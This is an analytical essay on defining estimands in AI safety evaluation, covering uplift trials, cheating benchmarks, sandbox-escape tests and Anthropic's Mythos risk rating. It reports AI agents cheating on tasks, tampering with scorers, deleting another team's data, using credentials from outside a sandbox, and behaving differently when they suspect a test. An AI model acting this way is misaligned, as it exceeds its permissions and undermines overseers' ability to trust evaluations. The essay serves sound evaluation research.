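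- The suppressed model is in the state that it would be in during real use. A model that has lost the thought "this is a test" doesn't necessarily think "this is real", and pushing too hard may produce a state that never occurs naturally.
- The tasks, tools and surrounding software match real use, or the analyst can reweight the results to match.
- Models in real use hardly ever suspect a test, or the analyst accounts for the cases where they do.

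Researchers can estimate the side effects of suppressing the test direction by disturbing the model equally strongly in unrelated directions. Suppose misconduct occurs in 2 percent of runs normally, 8 percent with the test direction suppressed, and 5 percent with the unrelated disturbances. Disruption alone could then account for half the increase of 6 percentage points, leaving 3 points for the effect of recognizing tests. This is only an approximation, because unrelated directions don't have the same side effects. For example, the test direction could overlap with the model's representation of a request as ethically doubtful. Suppressing it would then also make the model less careful, and the 3 points would overstate the effect of recognizing tests.

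The method has three advantages. It works on suspicion that the model never voices, and Anthropic's tools detected unvoiced signs of awareness in about 29 percent of Mythos Preview's main behavioural tests. It avoids the selection problems that come from discarding runs, because it keeps every scenario in the sample. It also doesn't require evaluators to build a test that a very capable model can't recognise as one.

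A rise in misconduct after suppression is more trustworthy evidence than no rise. If misconduct rises well beyond what intervening on unrelated directions produces, developers have good reason to doubt the ordinary test score, even if they can't say exactly what they suppressed. If it doesn't rise, the model may behave well regardless of tests, or the suppression may have failed. The model may still recognise tests after it stops mentioning them, so a better check is whether it can still tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. However, it could also lose that ability because the intervention has confused it.

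Outside evaluators usually can't check any of this, because doing so requires access to the model's internal values. They depend on developers to run the experiment and publish the result, which is why cheema's complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card matters.

### Comparing tests with real use

A test that the model can't distinguish from real use would make suppression unnecessary. Souly and colleagues tried to build one for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They logged how staff at UK AISI used the tool, then had a language model summarise the tasks. They ran the same tasks through their simulation and asked several Claude models which of two transcripts came from an evaluation.

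Because the tasks were the same, any difference had to come from the environment, such as unnatural users or implausible computer output. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the simulated transcript 62 percent of the time. Most models did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the simulation of everyday coding was good enough to fool them most of the time.

The most important scenarios that Souly and colleagues wrote gave a model the chance to sabotage AI safety research. All the Claude models they tested still judged these to be more like evaluations than the real transcripts were. The researchers found no sabotage by any of four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. But when they reasoned before acting, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 percent.

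Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task itself may be unavoidable, and that it does less damage than suspicion caused by a poor simulation. A model that met the same high-stakes task in real use would be suspicious there too, so the test would still be representative. This argument is right as long as the tasks are the same. It could fail once developers routinely give models such work, because a model that has handled many real safety projects has less reason to think that the next one is a test.

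The comparison also measures how transcripts look rather than how often models misbehave. All the real transcripts came from one organisation's staff using Sonnet 4.5. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that a model's conduct, like its benchmark score, depends on its setup, so a test that matches UK AISI's use of Claude Code may not match a hospital's use of the same model.

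Reviewers could estimate behaviour in real use directly by counting the misconduct in each of a random sample of real sessions. They would not need to know what the model believes, because the sample includes whatever suspicion arises naturally. This method cannot be used before release, when there are no real sessions to sample, and it needs a very large sample if misconduct is rare. It also finds only the misconduct that reviewers can recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues repeat Anthropic's warning that its monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier break-ins, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

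## What does a trial of people using AI estimate?

Tests of a model on its own leave out the person who will use it. Some trials therefore give one group of people access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of a group without it. Researchers use the term uplift for how much access improves people's performance over a stated alternative. An uplift figure has a definite meaning only if researchers specify who the people are, which AI system they get and with which safeguards, what the comparison group may use, how long everyone has, and what counts as success.

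### The comparison group

Suppose 20 percent of novices succeed at a task within a week when they have internet access and a new model with its safeguards off. The numbers here are invented.

| Comparison group has | Success rate | Uplift in points | Ratio | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside information | 2% | 18 | 10 | How much do the model and the internet add together? |
| Internet search without AI | 10% | 10 | 2 | What does the model add to what people can already look up? |
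| Internet search and an older model | 16% | 4 | 1.25 | What does the new model add to the one people already have? |

The same 20 percent success rate gives an uplift of 18, 10 or 4 points, depending on what it is compared with. The uplift also depends on the safeguards. If switching them on lowers the success rate from 20 to 12 percent, the uplift over internet search falls from 10 points to 2. The 2-point figure describes the released product, and the 10-point figure describes what could happen if its safeguards failed.

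Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run such trials or similar studies. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before the AI assistant Copilot arrived, so even a study of Copilot against "no AI" compares it with some earlier technology. Another warned of a "boiling frog" problem when the reference point keeps moving. If each new model multiplies success by 1.3, no single comparison with the previous model looks alarming, but five releases multiply success by 3.7.

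METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses an older model as the comparison. In this November pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them up to eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot didn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. Fable 5's speed-up over working without AI would be 3.6 times if Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, but only 1.8 times if Opus 4.6 didn't help.

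A comparison group without AI is also getting harder to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients in the control group usually can't get the drug outside the trial.

### Being given AI and using it

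*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for these trials, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It distinguishes two estimands, the effect of being assigned AI access and the effect among people who actually used the AI, and recommends reporting them separately. A company deciding whether to buy licences for its staff needs the effect of being assigned access, because some staff will ignore the tool. The effect among actual users is closer to what someone worried about a determined attacker needs.

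One guideline makes the effect of assignment the main analysis and calls the effect among users a "sensitivity check", which blurs the distinction between the two. The effect among users is a different estimand, so estimating it isn't a sensitivity analysis in ICH's sense, and a gap between the two estimates doesn't show that either is sensitive to its assumptions.

The paper also recommends a template for claims, which states the population and task, the AI access that people were assigned, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period, and then adds that going beyond this scope needs more evidence. The paper prefers "treatment effect" to "uplift" as a main term because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, and a treatment effect can be positive, negative or zero.

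### Software developers in early 2025

METR's first trial of software developers shows why a neutral term is useful. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and chance decided for each task whether they could use AI. Becker and colleagues stated their target as a formula:

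S = E[completion time with AI allowed] ÷ E[completion time with AI disallowed] − 1

Allowing AI made the work take 19 percent longer across 246 tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had predicted AI would save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent.

The formula defines an effect of permission. In recordings that the researchers labelled, developers didn't use AI in 16.4 percent of the cases where they were free to. Dividing by the share that did use it, as in the invented drug trial, gives a rough effect of use:

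19 ÷ 0.836 ≈ 23 percent

This assumes that permission to use AI slows people down only if they use it, and that the tasks where they used AI would have taken about as long as the other tasks if they had done them without it. It also leaves out the three cases of cheating that the researchers found in 54 recordings.

The raw average times give a slowdown of 34 percent instead of 19. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19 percent comes from a regression that corrects for this. So 34 and 19 both estimate S, but 23 estimates a different quantity.

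Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or better AI. They found evidence that the slowdown came partly from the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and from the projects' size and complexity.

### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results and explain why they don't trust them.

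| Developers | Change in completion time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, so METR's trial lost many of the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

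A developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24 percent. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the total falls from 80 hours to 72, a saving of 10 percent. The randomization is still valid, and 10 percent is the correct answer for the eight remaining tasks. But they are a different population from the original ten, and no analysis of them can show how much time AI would save on the two withheld tasks.

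Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to the condition without AI, and one developer finished none of them. This separate problem arises after randomization, so the finished tasks in the two conditions are no longer alike, and the estimate can be wrong even for the tasks that developers did submit. If developers abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

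Becker and colleagues conclude that their estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers. This is plausible but depends on the developers being right about which tasks AI helps with most, and developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether it helped. A reanalysis of the data by the pseudonymous writer TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives some support to the developers' judgement. It found a speed-up of 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6 percent overall, but it covers only tasks that developers were still willing to submit.

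Between the two trials the tools improved, but the developers also got more practice, the pay fell, and six of the original 16 dropped out. The change from +19 to −18 percent therefore doesn't measure progress in AI alone either.

METR considered several new designs, each of which changes what the trial estimates. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing removes the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but makes it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed task also prevents withholding, but the result applies only to that task. The November pilot used a fixed task and gave both groups a model. Nobody had to give up AI, which should make recruitment easier, but the pilot can't estimate the effect of having AI compared with having none.

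### Novices and biology

Trials of biological risk usually test whether AI lets beginners do things that used to take training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used problems that people solve at a computer.

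| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 people with at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience | 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments |
| AI | Mid-2025 models from three developers, with safety classifiers off | Several models of about the same generation, with safeguards |
| Comparison | Internet with language models blocked | Internet without language models |
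| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Success | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of problems |
| Result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

The results are compatible because answering a hard question about laboratory work is a different outcome from doing the work. Anyone who quotes only "novices were four times as accurate" or only "AI made no significant difference" leaves out the outcome measured, which is the part of the estimand that explains why the results differ.

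Zhang and colleagues' figure rests on a weaker design than the laboratory trial. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. They may also have learned things with AI that helped them later without it, which would make the effect look too small. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The study therefore compares people with AI to people without it, and also compares assisted people to the AI alone, but only the first comparison measures uplift.

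In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people assigned to AI access completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 assigned to internet access alone. Worded as the 2026 guidelines recommend, the result is that among novices working in a supplied laboratory over eight weeks, assignment to AI access multiplied the completion rate by an estimated 0.79 (95 percent interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access alone.

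Other outcomes looked better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added a model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

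Hong and colleagues also analysed a "per-protocol set" of 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished everything early. In this set, 79.7 percent of the AI group succeeded at one of the individual tasks, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group (P = 0.025). Among everyone randomized, the rates were 68.8 and 55.3 percent (P = 0.059). The analysis of the smaller set doesn't estimate the per-protocol effect, although Hong and colleagues describe it as showing the effect under ideal adherence. It compares the people who kept attending in each group, and AI access may have influenced who stayed. Each group kept 64 people, which is reassuring, but they may be different kinds of people. The rule also required participants to use their assigned tools just one time or more, so someone who attended every session and asked a model a single question counted as adherent. The P value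 of 0.025 is also well above the 0.005 threshold that the 2026 guidelines set for new claims about AI.

### Reading a null result

According to the guidelines, a non-significant result doesn't imply that there is no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, a ratio of about 2.1. The actual rates were so low that the interval for the ratio reaches 2.62 and still includes the effect they designed the trial to find. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

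The trial gives a fairly good estimate of how often novices like these succeed with AI, but a poor estimate of how much AI multiplies their chances. Of the 77 novices with AI, 4 succeeded, which gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 percent. That interval excludes both the planned 40.4 percent and the 27 percent that subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted.

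The effect of assignment could hide a larger effect among heavy users. Some people in the AI group hardly used the models, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens (words or word fragments), and 40 percent never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues checked one task and found that people who used the models more did not do significantly better on it. They take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. The evidence is weak because heavy use wasn't randomly assigned, people who were struggling may have asked for more help, and the interval for the effect of heavier use was wide.

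All participants got four hours of training in using language models before randomization. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected that a complete novice might get little from AI at first and much more after six months of practice. The trial's result applies to people with about four hours of training, and could be different after a longer course. Poor technique probably doesn't fully explain the result, though. The models often gave wrong information for one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

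The treatment also changed during the trial, because participants got new models as developers released them. Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison between groups can remain valid when everyone with access gets an update at the same time, but the study then estimates the effect of a changing product. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those in the trial. An upper limit on what novices achieved with mid-2025 models isn't an upper limit on what they could achieve with the newer ones, and reanalyzing the old data can't provide one. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

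One of the laboratory trial's co-authors argues in a post for METR (2026) that the result was still very informative as a snapshot of mid-2025, even if such trials may be out of date before anyone can use them. The result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk at the time. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. That baseline will help readers interpret a later trial that finds, for example, an uplift of 15 percentage points.

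This defence holds as long as the claim states its population and conditions. The 13 percent limit applies to people like these participants, working with these models, within eight weeks. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials, which made success easier than for someone starting from nothing. But they had to work alone and couldn't study the subject outside the sessions, which made it harder. Real attackers could therefore do better or worse than the limit suggests.

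*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do, and that seeking statistical power makes no sense for them. Such a description can show where novices get stuck and which advice misleads them. But a regulator can't learn from watching a few people fail whether 1 percent or 30 percent of such people would succeed, and a null result from a small study can easily give false reassurance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says researchers should state what their study did and didn't have the power to show, which is useful whichever approach they take.

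Because trial results go out of date, the co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year, testing several models together, and using the results to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run before each release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark. The plan relies on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so it doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can already download.

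## How does an unstated target mislead claims about safety?

A safety claim can be false even when the number behind it is correct. People who don't state the target tend to make one of four mistakes. They answer an easier question than the one that matters, choose the target after seeing the results, compare numbers with different targets, or apply a result outside the population it came from.

### Answering an easier question

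Anthropic had specialists attempt difficult scientific tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. In a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed "without Claude Mythos 5.2", according to the model's system card (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

The important question is how much the model adds to what such people could do anyway. Asking them is much easier than running a trial with a comparison group, but it only measures their opinion, which can be wrong. Developers in METR's first trial, for example, believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The phrase "without Claude Mythos 5.2" is also ambiguous, since it could mean without any AI or with a slightly older model. Anthropic presented these answers as what participants said, so only readers who cite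 them as measured uplift are making a mistake.

Interpretability researchers make a similar substitution when they test whether a component affects an answer and then write that the component "encodes" a concept. In Joshi and colleagues' pilot study, roughly half of the rated claims used wording that went beyond the evidence.

### Choosing the target after the results

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. The evidence it reported was mixed. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz describes the general procedure as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it.

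Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of looking safe on each of five independent measures. A developer who names one measure in advance will wrongly clear the model 20 percent of the time, but one who looks at all five and relies on the most reassuring will clear it about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but outsiders can't rule it out unless they know the rule for choosing a measure beforehand.

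Analyses added later can still be useful if researchers label them as such. Hong and colleagues labeled the pooled model in their laboratory trial this way, so readers can give it less weight than the planned comparison.

### Comparing numbers with different targets

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

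| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

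UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of its capability tests, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives a rate of 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol over 475 runs. That is about eleven times Gray Swan's 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, but the gap doesn't establish an improvement because the tests used different tasks. AISI's models were searching for a hidden "flag" in hacking challenges, where cheating meant taking a shortcut that was banned or outside the task's scope. The newer model may be more honest, or ordinary tasks may offer fewer tempting shortcuts. Finding out would require running both models on the same test.

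A target can also change when someone retells a result. Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8 percent of runs, but Faisal writes that it did so in 0.8 percent of "scenarios". That can't be right, because there were 25 scenarios and a single one is 4 percent of them.

A single dataset can give very different attack success rates. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, people tried to break models' safeguards, and 2.8 percent of their 5.7 million attempts succeeded. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once. A developer needs the 2.8 percent to estimate how often an attack message works, but something closer to the 26 percent to estimate how many determined people will eventually succeed.

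The rise from 8.4 to 15 working days in the biology exercise is also hard to interpret. Graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce whatever each model's users had submitted, so more ambitious participants could have raised the figure even if the model was no better.

Failure rates from a deliberate search for failures can mislead when compared across models. Anthropic warns on its alignment research blog that it often tailors the scenarios in its searches to the models under investigation. A lower rate in another model may only mean that the researchers didn't find the scenario most likely to make that model fail.

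### Applying a result outside its population

Cawley's (2026) article on Gray Swan's results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, takes its headline from the view that such cheating "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher". This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Gray Swan's score covers only ordinary tasks. When the stakes are higher, a model might take more care, or it might cheat more because the reward is bigger.

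The same mistake can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model cheats on 1 percent of ordinary tasks and on every high-stakes task, and one task in a thousand is high-stakes. Its overall rate is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

An evaluator who saw only the overall rate would not notice the problem.

Anthropic was more careful when it re-created its cybersecurity incidents in simulation. Other models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right in this case, so Anthropic says it is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

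### The risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

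A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that appears to be the source of these figures. The test gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds that Siren has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may urge the model to search or to hurry, but they never authorise it to leave the sandbox. The models run without the safeguards of the released products.

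Siren distinguishes three outcomes: a model may reach outside the sandbox or try to, use what it finds there, or use it without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable authorisation in 0.6 to 1.6 percent of scenarios, compared with 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. The 3.1 percent figure seems to count any use, justified or not.

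Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, correctly says that the evidence comes from controlled tests. However, the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is in the use of outside resources. If "escape" means getting out of the sandbox, those numbers don't measure how much less often Mythos 5.2 escapes.

Gray Swan's 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 looks similar to the 3.1 percent, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. But the two numbers and the risk rating all have different targets:

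| | Sandbox test | Gray Swan's test | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 3.1% | 4.1% | "Low" |
| Situations | Routine tasks with a flawed sandbox and bait outside | Ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios | High-stakes situations in real use, inside and outside Anthropic |
| Outcome | Use of outside credentials or files | Several kinds of cheating | Serious harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour |
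| Summary | Share of scenarios | Share of runs, averaged over scenarios | A judgement about likelihood and severity |

To see what would connect the sandbox figure to the rating, we can write the rate of serious harm through this one route as a product:

harm per session = P(opportunity) × P(misuse, given an opportunity) × P(safeguards fail, given misuse) × P(serious harm, given that they fail)

The 3.1 percent is at best an estimate of the second factor. The test was not designed to measure how often opportunities arise. If one real session in 10,000 offers such an opportunity, the 3.1 percent implies about 3 misuses per million sessions before any safeguards act, compared with 310 if one session in 100 does.

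Even using the 3.1 percent for the second factor assumes that real opportunities tempt the model about as much as the bait did, and that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The rating also covers harms that don't involve a sandbox. To apply the result to those, we would have to assume that a model's willingness to use a stray password to finish a routine job is evidence of whether, for example, it would secretly do poor work on safety research. The two behaviors could have quite different causes.

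Anthropic's case for the rating is much broader than this test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August before Mythos 5.2 existed, sets out the structure of the argument in eight claims. Among them are that:

- models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly
- the expected harm from known misalignment is low
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely
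- monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

Support for the third claim comes from experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the way the models were trained, and the alignment assessment. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

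Anthropic also reports that monitoring of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, found no overtly malicious actions, long-term strategic deception or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Monitoring avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it can miss misconduct.

The history of the rating confirms that it doesn't simply follow the sandbox score. In June, Anthropic corrected a summary to say that the alignment risk from Mythos 5 was "very low", not "low". So Mythos 5.2 has a worse rating than Mythos 5, even though it uses outside resources less than a tenth as often. Anthropic may not have had the 39 percent figure in June. It moved the rating to "low" because incidents had made the company less certain, not because of a test score. That is sensible, because a rating should reflect doubts about the evidence as well as the results.

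The sandbox result is good evidence that Anthropic greatly reduced one kind of misconduct in one kind of test, but it adds only a little support for rating the risk "low". Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the rating but calls such assessments "ultimately a function of vibes". Anthropic could partly answer him by stating which harms, over what period and at what rate, would make the risk more than low.

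### Would stating the estimand first help?

Medicine has the longest experience with stating estimands, but trial teams have adopted the practice slowly. *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 50 protocols published in October 2020, about a year after ICH adopted its guideline. None explicitly described the estimand for the main outcome, and in 74 percent the reviewers couldn't work it out from the rest of the protocol.

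A later review of UK research protocols, *Are estimands being correctly used?* (2025), searched a database of 29,212 trials and found the word "estimand" in 122 protocols, or 0.4 percent. That figure may understate recent practice if many of the trials predate the guideline. Of the 122 protocols, 81 tried to define at least one attribute of an estimand. All 81 were for drug trials. At least 76 of these trials had industry sponsors, and no sponsor was given for the other five. This suggests that researchers define estimands mainly when regulators demand it.

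Both reviews count how often protocols describe an estimand, which doesn't show whether describing it changes anyone's conclusions. Direct evidence that it does is hard to find. The dupilumab trial shows that readers can mistake one effect for another when the target is unstated, and METR's developer trials show that the answer depends on which tasks are included. These findings give good reason to expect a benefit from stating the estimand, but they don't measure that benefit. Researchers could test the practice by giving teams the same data and question, asking a random half to write down the estimand first, and comparing the two groups' conclusions.

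In AI safety, the most likely benefit of stating the target is that readers would notice some mistakes sooner. If news reports had repeated that the 3.1 percent figure measures the use of outside resources, fewer readers would mistake it for an escape rate. Stating the population would also make it obvious when someone applies a result to a different population, although it wouldn't show whether the result holds there.

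### Cost, precision, exploration and unanswerable questions

Writing specifications takes time that researchers could spend on experiments, but much of it can be done quickly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains in one sentence that the safeguards were off, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". Estimating a difficult target is more work and may take dozens of training runs. Researchers without the resources for that can state a target that is easier to estimate and limit their claim to it.

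A precise question can have an imprecise answer, as with the per-protocol effect in the invented drug trial. Still, a detailed definition can make a rough judgement look scientific, and forcing a number onto "low" could do the same. A harder problem is that a team may carefully define an easy target and let readers assume it is the important one. Stating the decision the result should inform makes this easier to spot but doesn't prevent it.

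Stating a target in advance could harm exploratory research. Someone looking for unknown failures can't define them beforehand, and a strict plan might discourage them from following up a surprise. Once they have found a failure, anyone who wants to report how often it happens can define the behaviour and the population, then test fresh cases.

The remaining objection is that the most important targets may be impossible to estimate. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) proves that if a target is not identifiable, neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power can help. For example, one model might always behave well, while another behaves well only when it suspects a test. If every test makes both models suspicious, no number of tests can distinguish them.

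Sosa and Betancourt list five alternatives: collect data under a new design, make stronger assumptions, bring in outside evidence, change the target, or report the range of answers that fit the data. If a model suspects it is being tested, for example, researchers could examine its internal activations, assume that suspicion has no effect, monitor real use, or limit the claim to behaviour in tests.

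Reporting a range is the most cautious choice, but the range may be very wide. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80 of 100 runs and behaves well in all 80, but misbehaves in 2 of the other 20. If it had suspected nothing in any run, it might have misbehaved in 2 to 82 of the 100. That range is too wide to support a claim of safety. A developer who had stated the target first would have known that the test needed a different design.

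### A completed specification

Suppose a company finds that its fine-tuned support model tells customers with slow computers to switch off their security software. An attribution method identifies 400 of the 20,000 fine-tuning documents as the likely cause, and the company wants to claim that "removing these documents removes this behaviour".

"Removes" needs a definition. In Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment, a success rate of 5.3 percent after removal was a good result because removing every poisoned example still left a rate of 5.0 percent. The specification below, whose details are all invented, follows ICH's order, with the estimand before the estimator. The company completes everything above the results before it retrains any models.

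| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to leave the 400 documents out of the next fine-tuning run |
| Models covered | All models that this fine-tuning procedure could produce from the same base model with different random seeds |
| Questions covered | Customers' questions in English about slow computers, like those in last year's logs |
| Change | Leave out all 400 documents together |
| Comparison | Fine-tune on all 20,000 documents |
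| Held fixed | The base model, the number of training steps and the step sizes; other documents fill the gaps in the batches |
| Outcome | Whether the answer tells the customer to switch off security software |
| Intercurrent event | If the model refuses to answer, count this as not giving the advice, and report refusals separately |
| Summary | The average rate of bad advice over seeds and questions without the 400 documents, and the difference from the rate with them |
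| Meaning of "removes" | The whole 95% confidence interval for the rate without the documents is below 1% |
| Estimator | Fine-tune with 20 seeds on each dataset and ask each model the same 1,000 logged questions, none of which helped to select the documents; a language model grades the answers and staff check a random 500 |
| Control | Fine-tune with the same 20 seeds after leaving out 400 random documents instead |
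| Assumptions | Future questions resemble the logged ones, the next run uses the same procedure, and the grader rarely misses the bad advice |
| Sensitivity analysis | Grade the answers again with a different model, and correct the rates for the errors that staff find |
| Results | 38% with all documents; 0.4% without the 400 (95% interval 0.2% to 0.6%); 37% without 400 random documents; 0.9% for the worst single model without the 400 |
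| Claim supported | "Fine-tuning this base model without these 400 documents reduces the advice from 38% to below 1% of such questions, on average over seeds." |
| Claims not supported | That any single document caused the behaviour; that editing the existing model would remove it; that the result holds for other base models; or that every new run will stay below 1%, since 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% |
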